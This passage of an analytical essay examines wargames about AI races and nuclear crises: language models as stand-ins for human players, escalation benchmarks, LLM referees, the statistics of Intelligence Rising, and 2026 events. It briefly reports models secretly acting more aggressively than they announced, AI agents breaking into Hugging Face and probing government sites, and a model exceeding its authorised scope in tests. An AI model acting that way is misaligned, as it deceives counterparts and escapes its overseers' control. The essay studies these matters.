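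Matching how often people choose Unsafe is not enough to make a language model a good substitute for them. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but responded to different things. The opponent's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's choices, and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51 per cent, although it chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did. A researcher studying whether inspections would make a race safer might get different answers from the two models.

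Giving the models personalities does not solve the problem. The researchers told models how willing to take risks they should be. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, but attitudes to risk had hardly mattered in the human experiment. A researcher could probably find a description that produced the human average, but the match would then come from the instructions.

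Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played the races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither became steadily less safe as the number of players increased, whereas developers in the race models usually do. However, the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these races do not isolate the effect of competition.

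With no assigned personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. With a bold personality, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. The researchers suspect the pattern reversed because players who choose Unsafe more often are more likely to be in the lead, not because leading makes them bolder.

### Rules, wording and textbook games

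A model can choose sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the game. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, hundreds of questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the payoff for a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time, and correctly calculated expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. The researchers audited only this model in this way, and the larger models might do much better.

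They also retold the race as eight different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed Qwen's choices, by up to 34 percentage points, when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe, although the game was the same. The researchers are cautious about this result because the model had failed a comprehension test for this version and the experiment did not fully separate the effect of the letters from differences between repetitions. The choices may reflect confusion rather than strategy.

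A model has probably read many explanations of famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma, so it may recognise one and repeat the textbook answer without comparing the payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* cites Wu and colleagues (2024), who changed the usual conventions behind 11 kinds of task and found that models did worse on all of them. A researcher can test for recitation by changing one payoff so that the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, while keeping the story the same. A model that reasons from the payoffs should then choose according to how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back.

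Publishing an experiment's results can also make it a less reliable test of later models. The data from people who played the race game are public, so a future model may train on them. If that model then plays as people did, it may have learned their choices from the data rather than become a better substitute for people in other games.

### An artificial Russia

Open-ended games make a model's behaviour harder to score. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior officers from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, which begins when Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The institute's instructions gave Russian institutions different weights, with Putin's regime weighted most heavily. They also penalised moves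 that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home.

When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way. It also protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the inspection look like aggression. The allies then disagreed about whether to keep up the pressure. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the model's behaviour coherent and recognised its tendency to apply pressure that Russia could deny.

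They also found it too rational. It escalated in regular steps and never threatened to use nuclear weapons. Wolfe attributes this partly to how such models are trained and partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Putin's personality.

The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and it based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't provide for such zones. Hogan and Brennen consider a model's tendency to make things up essential to open-ended play. That may be true of a game about invented countries, but in a game about real ones, players may waste time responding to something impossible.

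Wolfe concludes that the model gave the allies the kind of difficult choices a human team would have. But no human team played Russia in the same crisis, so the judges could only compare the model with their own idea of Russia, and the test does not show whether the model or a human team would have been more realistic.

The model once proposed a UN-hosted Arctic environmental conference, which Wolfe describes as lacking a clear purpose. Wolfe suggests giving later versions a sensitivity to humiliation and a taste for brinkmanship. A model with those traits might look more like the Russia the experts know, but it would probably offer fewer agreements. A low rate of agreement would then partly reflect the experts' beliefs, which affects what such a game can show about cooperation.

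### Models as themselves

A language model may be worth studying even if it is a poor substitute for a president, because officials may ask models for advice or let them negotiate. A response to one recent study in War on the Rocks argues that when language models play wargames, the results are data about the models, not about the human behaviour behind conflict. The comparisons with human racers and with experts' ideas of Russia test whether models can stand in for people. Most of the research on nuclear crises is better evidence about the models. However, researchers usually assign the models roles, so their choices also reflect their predictions of how those characters would behave.

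The best-known early results date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues ran games between invented nations in which most models escalated and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Developers have since replaced the models tested in these studies.

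In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played one of these games against a copy of itself. Every turn, each model announced what it intended to do and secretly chose what it would actually do. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its record when little was at stake was therefore a poor guide to whether it would do what it announced in a nuclear crisis.

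The results were very different in games with a deadline. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

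No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. The most conciliatory move any model made, a return to the starting position, accounted for 7 per cent of all moves. This is worrying in a possible negotiator, but a concession could not lead to a shared victory because every game ended with a winner and a loser. The games therefore do not show whether the models would accept a compromise that benefited both sides.

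In each of Payne's games, at least one side sent nuclear signals, such as putting its forces on alert. In the George Mason study, the model playing Russia never made a nuclear threat. The studies used different models, instructions and ways of choosing a move, so neither shows how aggressive language models are in general.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) vary the question more systematically. They turned 151 nuclear scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger, then gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and asked for recommended actions. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising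 North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share for three models.

The models differed much less on other nuclear questions. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of models and found significant differences in 27 of 28 pairs on escalation, but in only 10 on arms control and none on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. A model's behavior in a crisis may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it would recommend signing a treaty.

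A model often changed its answer when given the same prompt again. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. If a model gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt, all five would agree on about 44 per cent of prompts, but at least four would agree on 84 per cent. The gap between 67 and 84 per cent suggests that the models are steady on some prompts and very unsteady on others. An official who asked only once would not know whether the model would usually give the same answer.

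The CIA has used Snow Globe to study models as advisers. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people chose AI assistants with personalities such as "Pacifist" and "Aggressor". Three quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested something they had not considered, so only four of the six can have answered. All of the respondents thought their assistant seemed accurate, which measures their confidence in the advice rather than its correctness.

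Brennan and colleagues also found that the choice of model can limit the range of advice given. In earlier tests, the small model Mistral 7B often favoured diplomacy even when its assigned personality did not. A more aggressive model could make the same crisis look harder to settle.

### The referee's leanings

When a language model referees a game, its biases can affect every player. Its rulings can also be arbitrary, even if their speed is useful in a classroom. A few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year, according to the college's journal War Room (2026).

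In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Epstein (2026) tested how much rulings depend on the referee, using 378 actions from nine games about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The players followed a script and the dice rolls stayed the same, so only the referee's decisions could change the results.

For example, a player says that an action has a 60 per cent chance of success and rolls a 10 on a 20-sided die. Under the rulebook, the target is 9 and the roll gains 2 for the strength of the player's arguments, so the action succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro is free to set the target, it sets 12 and adds nothing to the roll, so the same action fails.

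Epstein had two models make the same rulings again and counted how many results changed:

| Referee | Adjusts the rulebook's target | Sets its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 14% |

These differences add up over a game. If an ending depends on five rulings, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of changing when the referee repeats it, the chance that at least one will change is 14 per cent. At 15 per cent per ruling, the chance is 56 per cent. Researchers who run such a game once could mistake the referee's inconsistency for an effect of the players' strategy.

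Overall success rates can hide changes in which actions succeed. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the total number of successes rose by only 8. If most of the 16 new failures had been attempts to verify a treaty, the game would have made cooperation look harder, even though the panel was no stricter than the rulebook on average.

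A consistent referee can also be wrong. The rulebook always gives the same result, but it bases its target on the player's estimate. A player who claims an 80 per cent chance of success instead of 60 gets a target of 5 instead of 9, so exaggerating always helps the player. Disagreement within the panel did not help identify doubtful rulings either. Epstein, who works with the project that built the game, measured how much the rulings varied, not which were right. Judging that would require knowing what the actions would have achieved in reality, which is usually what the game was meant to explore.

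## How far a game's results can be trusted

Nobody can yet check most games about AI against reality, because the events they represent have not happened. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the game. If a player finds a clever way to steal an AI model, real companies may want to guard against it, even if the facilitator was too generous in letting it succeed. But the game doesn't show how often such thefts would work.

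### Four kinds of claim

People use games to support claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A course of events is conceivable | A company signs a treaty and secretly breaks it | One run that experts find believable |
| A plan has a weakness | A treaty has no means of detecting secret research | One run, and a check that the weakness exists outside the game |
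| A change of rules changes behaviour | Inspections reduce cheating | Many runs with and without inspections, with groups assigned at random |
| Something happens at a certain rate in reality | Half of all AI treaties would fail | Realistic players and rules, many runs, and real cases to compare them with |

The evidence gets scarcer further down the table. Almost any game can show that something is conceivable. Only a few studies, such as the laboratory race of Fernández Domingos and Han, compare behaviour under different rules. No game can yet show how often AI treaties fail, because there are no real AI treaties to check the results against.

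*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) begins with questions that military planners might ask. One is whether hypersonic weapons make the world less stable, which researchers could study by running a game with and without the weapons. Another is whether Russia will use tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine. A game could suggest how Russia might come to use them, but not how likely that is.

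A participant in early crisis games told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, how one game exposed a weakness in a plan. Officials had agreed that a crisis would unfold in stages and had planned a response to each. After about two and a half days of play, everyone agreed that the plan had mainly shifted the debate from what to do next to which stage they were in, with the same arguments as before. An agreement to pause AI development at a certain level of capability could fail in the same way if companies disputed whether a model had reached it. One run of a game is enough to raise that concern, and the drafters of an agreement can then check their own text for the flaw.

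### Moves nobody would have listed

Games can reveal possibilities that analysts would miss on their own. In a 1987 essay, which the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that games differ from ordinary analysis because nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can write "a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent in a game can supply some of them. Schelling accepted that games also motivate people and let them try policies they would not want to propose seriously, but he saw no reason why ordinary analysis could not, in principle, produce the same insights as a game that offered only these benefits.

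A game can reveal unexpected moves only if the opponents think differently. In a Georgia Tech simulation, one player surprised the organisers by suddenly closing China's borders, but a language model playing against a copy of itself will probably overlook the same moves as its opponent. Human groups can share blind spots too. In Intelligence Rising, players often resisted a scenario in which one company became rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the players may have been right about how markets work, or may have found an extreme outcome hard to imagine. They point out that the East India Company once had comparable dominance.

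Schelling also thought that actions could send a clearer message than words. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy believed that the Soviet leader Khrushchev would ignore words and had to "see you move", so the blockade of Cuba was itself a message. In a game, players can find out afterwards how others understood their moves. A team that announced a pause in AI research might learn that its rivals thought it was bluffing, and might also learn what would have convinced them.

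Schelling's argument supports using games to find dangers and options, which people then have to assess in other ways, because the argument does not show how likely a surprising move is. If no analyst has ever thought of an attack, a real government may never think of it either.

### How many runs are enough

Robert Rubel warned in the *Naval War College Review* that games can produce valid knowledge but also "valid-looking garbage". In his 2006 paper *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, he argued that players always learn something from a game, whatever its purpose, so the question is whether what they learn is true and useful. According to *wargaming research*, an academic's web page, organisations spend tens of millions of dollars a year on wargames, but many professionals consider wargaming an art that nobody can evaluate systematically.

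Some researchers have tried to make wargaming more scientific. Andrew Reddie and colleagues proposed in *Next-generation wargames* (*Science*, 2018) that researchers use online games to collect data from large numbers of people in repeatable experiments. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) see wargames as a way to study rare events for which there is little other evidence. They emphasise "ecological validity", meaning how closely a game's setting resembles the one in which people really make such decisions, and discuss how to recruit players, limit bias and judge whether results apply elsewhere. In the view of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC, 2026), wargames are distinctively valuable for their data on how people perceive, choose and adapt under constraints.

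A small number of runs says little about how often something happens, even when every run ends the same way. Suppose that an AI race game ends in war in 6 of 6 runs. If the true rate of war in that game were 54 per cent, the chance of six wars in a row would be 0.54⁶, or about 2.5 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval allows for a 2.5 per cent error at each end, so here it runs from about 54 to 100 per cent. For *n* runs that all end the same way, the lower limit is

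0.025^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all with the same ending | Lower limit for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 6 | 54% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 43 | 92% |

For example, participants in all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China. By this calculation, the true rate among similar groups could be as low as 40 per cent. Having more players in each run does not make the estimate more precise, because ten people who experience the same war in the same run provide only one observation of how the game ends.

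More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they cannot correct a biased game. Suppose a real crisis has a 30 per cent chance of leading to war, and a facilitator's rulings raise this to 90 per cent in the game. If 900 of 1,000 runs end in war, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 88 to 92 per cent, which is narrow but far from the true 30 per cent. An article in War on the Rocks argues that adding more technology to a wargame does not necessarily make the analysis more rigorous. Large online experiments and language models make it easier to collect many runs, but researchers still have to show that the rules and players resemble reality.

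### Where bias could enter the 43 games

The study of 43 Intelligence Rising games shows how several kinds of bias can combine. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of them. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the observations and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and existing facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks.

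The facilitators admit that they push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They also intended the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. A facilitator who wants players to take those risks seriously has a reason to make the danger vivid, and a single late ruling can determine how the game ends.

In response, they point to their structured procedure, in which each facilitator lists observations separately. This prevents one person from setting the agenda, but it cannot remove a belief that all three share. They also call for other teams to develop and run their own AI games and compare the lessons, which would be a much stronger check.

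The players came mostly through word of mouth, from groups already interested in AI strategy and risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. Of the 35 games held at least partly in person, 34 took place in Europe or the United States and one in Singapore. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that the players' knowledge made their actions more realistic. That knowledge probably helped with technical matters, but someone who studies AI risk may not act like a chief executive with investors to satisfy.

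This bias could make the games either understate or overstate how reckless real executives would be. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, which the facilitators say may reflect the players' personal views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. If the players were more worried about AI than real executives are, their failure to delay deployment is especially troubling. But worried players may also expect executives to be reckless and portray them that way.

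The players, mostly from Europe and the United States, were less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments and companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that even a confident portrayal may be inaccurate. Even so, the games affected the facilitators' views of China. When China won the race, it had often reduced the safety risks as much as possible, and over the years the facilitators became more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

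This change of view rests largely on how Western players imagine China. Schelling observed that a foreign role lets people criticise their own government without much risk, so a player who made China careful and predictable may have been commenting on Washington. Chinese players might portray China differently, and also make the American government more or less cautious than Americans do. Until someone runs games with Chinese players, the facilitators have little reason to become more or less accepting of a Chinese victory.

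The records are also incomplete. Facilitators filled in a form after 17 of the 43 games, or 40 per cent, and wrote reports for clients after about a quarter. They may have been more likely to document dramatic games. Suppose 12 of the 17 forms described a major cyberattack. Since any number of the other 26 games could also have had one, the total would be between 12 and 38 of the 43 games, or 28 to 88 per cent. This range does not account for errors of memory or chance.

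Finally, the study has no comparison group. Good outcomes often followed cooperation, but the facilitators did not assign some groups to cooperate and others to compete. Early games are also hard to compare with late ones, because later players knew more about AI risk. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, players were particularly likely to begin with concerns such as privacy and disinformation. The change in later games could come from the players' knowledge, events in the news or how the facilitators ran the game.

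Other people can easily leave out these limits when they report the results. In 2025, Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" about competition leading to the reckless adoption of unsafe technologies. The games show how such a race could happen, but they cannot confirm that it will, because the designers built in rewards for speed and many of the players were already alarmed.

### Does playing change people's minds?

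A game can teach people something useful even if it is a poor guide to the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that some players greatly changed their beliefs, and that the game made it easier to discuss the possibility that AI will transform society. Players also seemed to learn how other people's goals could frustrate their plans, and how much cybersecurity and computing power matter. The facilitators present these findings as impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. They promised a more rigorous evaluation using surveys and interviews, but do not appear to have published it.

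Researchers have surveyed participants before and after sessions with En-ROADS, an interactive climate simulation. UMass Lowell describes a study of 949 decision-makers in 37 sessions. About 32 per cent, roughly 300 people, completed both surveys. Such surveys can measure changes that a facilitator would only guess at. But the people who complete both may be those who liked the session most, and anyone may give the answers that the organisers seem to want.

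The organisers of Intelligence Rising could easily include a comparison group. If 100 people signed up, they could choose 50 at random to answer questions about AI before playing, while the other 50 answered the same questions afterwards. On average, the two halves would differ only in whether they had played yet. Asking everyone again six months later would show whether any change had lasted. Questions about what players had done, such as improving security at their company, would be more informative than questions about their opinions.

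### Better tests

To find out whether inspections reduce cheating, researchers could run the same game with and without them and assign each group of players to one version at random. Random assignment prevents the most safety-conscious groups from all choosing the version with inspections. Everything else, including the starting scenario and the number of turns, should stay the same.

Testing whether a rule changes players' behaviour takes many games. Suppose that cheating occurs in 80 per cent of games without inspections and 40 per cent with them. By the standard formula, researchers need about 23 games of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. The total of 46 is more games than the whole study of Intelligence Rising covered, and requires about 460 players if each game has ten. If inspections only reduce cheating to 60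 per cent, researchers need about 82 games of each version. Shorter games that focus on one decision, such as whether to keep a treaty, are the most practical way to run that many.

Facilitators who did not design the game should run at least some of the sessions, and each should run both versions. Otherwise, a difference between two facilitators could be mistaken for an effect of inspections. If outside experts gave an important move very different odds from the facilitator's, the organisers could also report how the experts' odds would change the result.

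Researchers should write down their predictions before the first game, as Fernández Domingos and Han did for their laboratory race. Intelligence Rising's designers, by contrast, chose a fast pace of AI progress for its effect on players. That pace later proved accurate, but it does not count as a successful prediction because the designers' real forecasts were slower.

Complete records, including those of dull and failed games, would also help. The Hoover Institution, an American research centre, aims to create an open archive of wargames, according to PolicyEd. A similar archive of AI games would let outsiders count events themselves instead of relying on what facilitators remember.

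### The games and the events of 2026

The events of 2026 can be roughly compared with the patterns in Intelligence Rising, a game in which governments usually reacted to problems after they had appeared. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested that governments that had become complacent about AI safety might return to it only after a "warning shot", such as an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls and external auditors. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord was voluntary. The order of events fits the pattern, but it does not show that the break-in led to the accord.

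Companies in the game also kept racing while urging governments to take safety seriously. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). That month, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5.

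But companies also held back in ways that no one would have expected from the games. In Intelligence Rising, no team ever delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training in August. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that in September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

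The rules may explain much of this difference. A turn in the game represents two years, so a team that waits for one turn gives its rivals far more time than OpenAI did by pausing for two weeks. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it held back the next model, whereas a team in the game may lose for good if a rival deploys RTAI first. OpenAI had already seen its models misbehave, but a team in the game rolls the dice for the safety of its RTAI only on deployment.

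Some of the people who mattered in 2026 have no team in the game. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the frontier* could pressure their companies, but two or three players usually represent a whole company in the game. The standard American company is Alphabet or Microsoft, although OpenAI and Anthropic made many of the year's most important decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had already acknowledged that start-ups were leading innovation and that the game represented them poorly. They had chosen Microsoft mainly because of its investment in OpenAI, assuming the partnership would last.

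It is too early to compare the year's agreements with those in the game. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries announced a dialogue on AI in September, with the next exchange due by November. The dialogue could begin the slow trust-building that gave players the best prospects in the games, or it could end without any agreement. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, which players rarely prioritized, but nobody yet knows how much the auditors will see or whether companies will act on what they find.

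Even the apparent matches between the game and real events are weak evidence of the game's accuracy. The study lists twelve groups of recurring events, so a reader who looks for similarities after the fact will probably find some. Many experts who had never played the game also expected companies to race and governments to react slowly. Four of the 43 games were for AI companies, so a few of the people making real decisions may have learned from the game.

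The largest gap is in the technology. Nobody has shown that any system of 2026 is RTAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared the generative AI of 2024 to a lower level of "transformative" AI, similar in importance to electricity or the internal combustion engine. The events of 2026 therefore resemble the early or middle turns of a game more than its ending. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can delay a product over safety concerns, but not what the same company would do if it thought the next release would decide the race.

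The accord allows a fairer test. The facilitators could write down now how many of the six companies they predict will have a working outside auditor in a year, and how many will have broken the accord. AI policy experts who have never played the game could do the same. If the facilitators' predictions were no more accurate than the experts', the games would not have given the facilitators any advantage in forecasting this part of the race.
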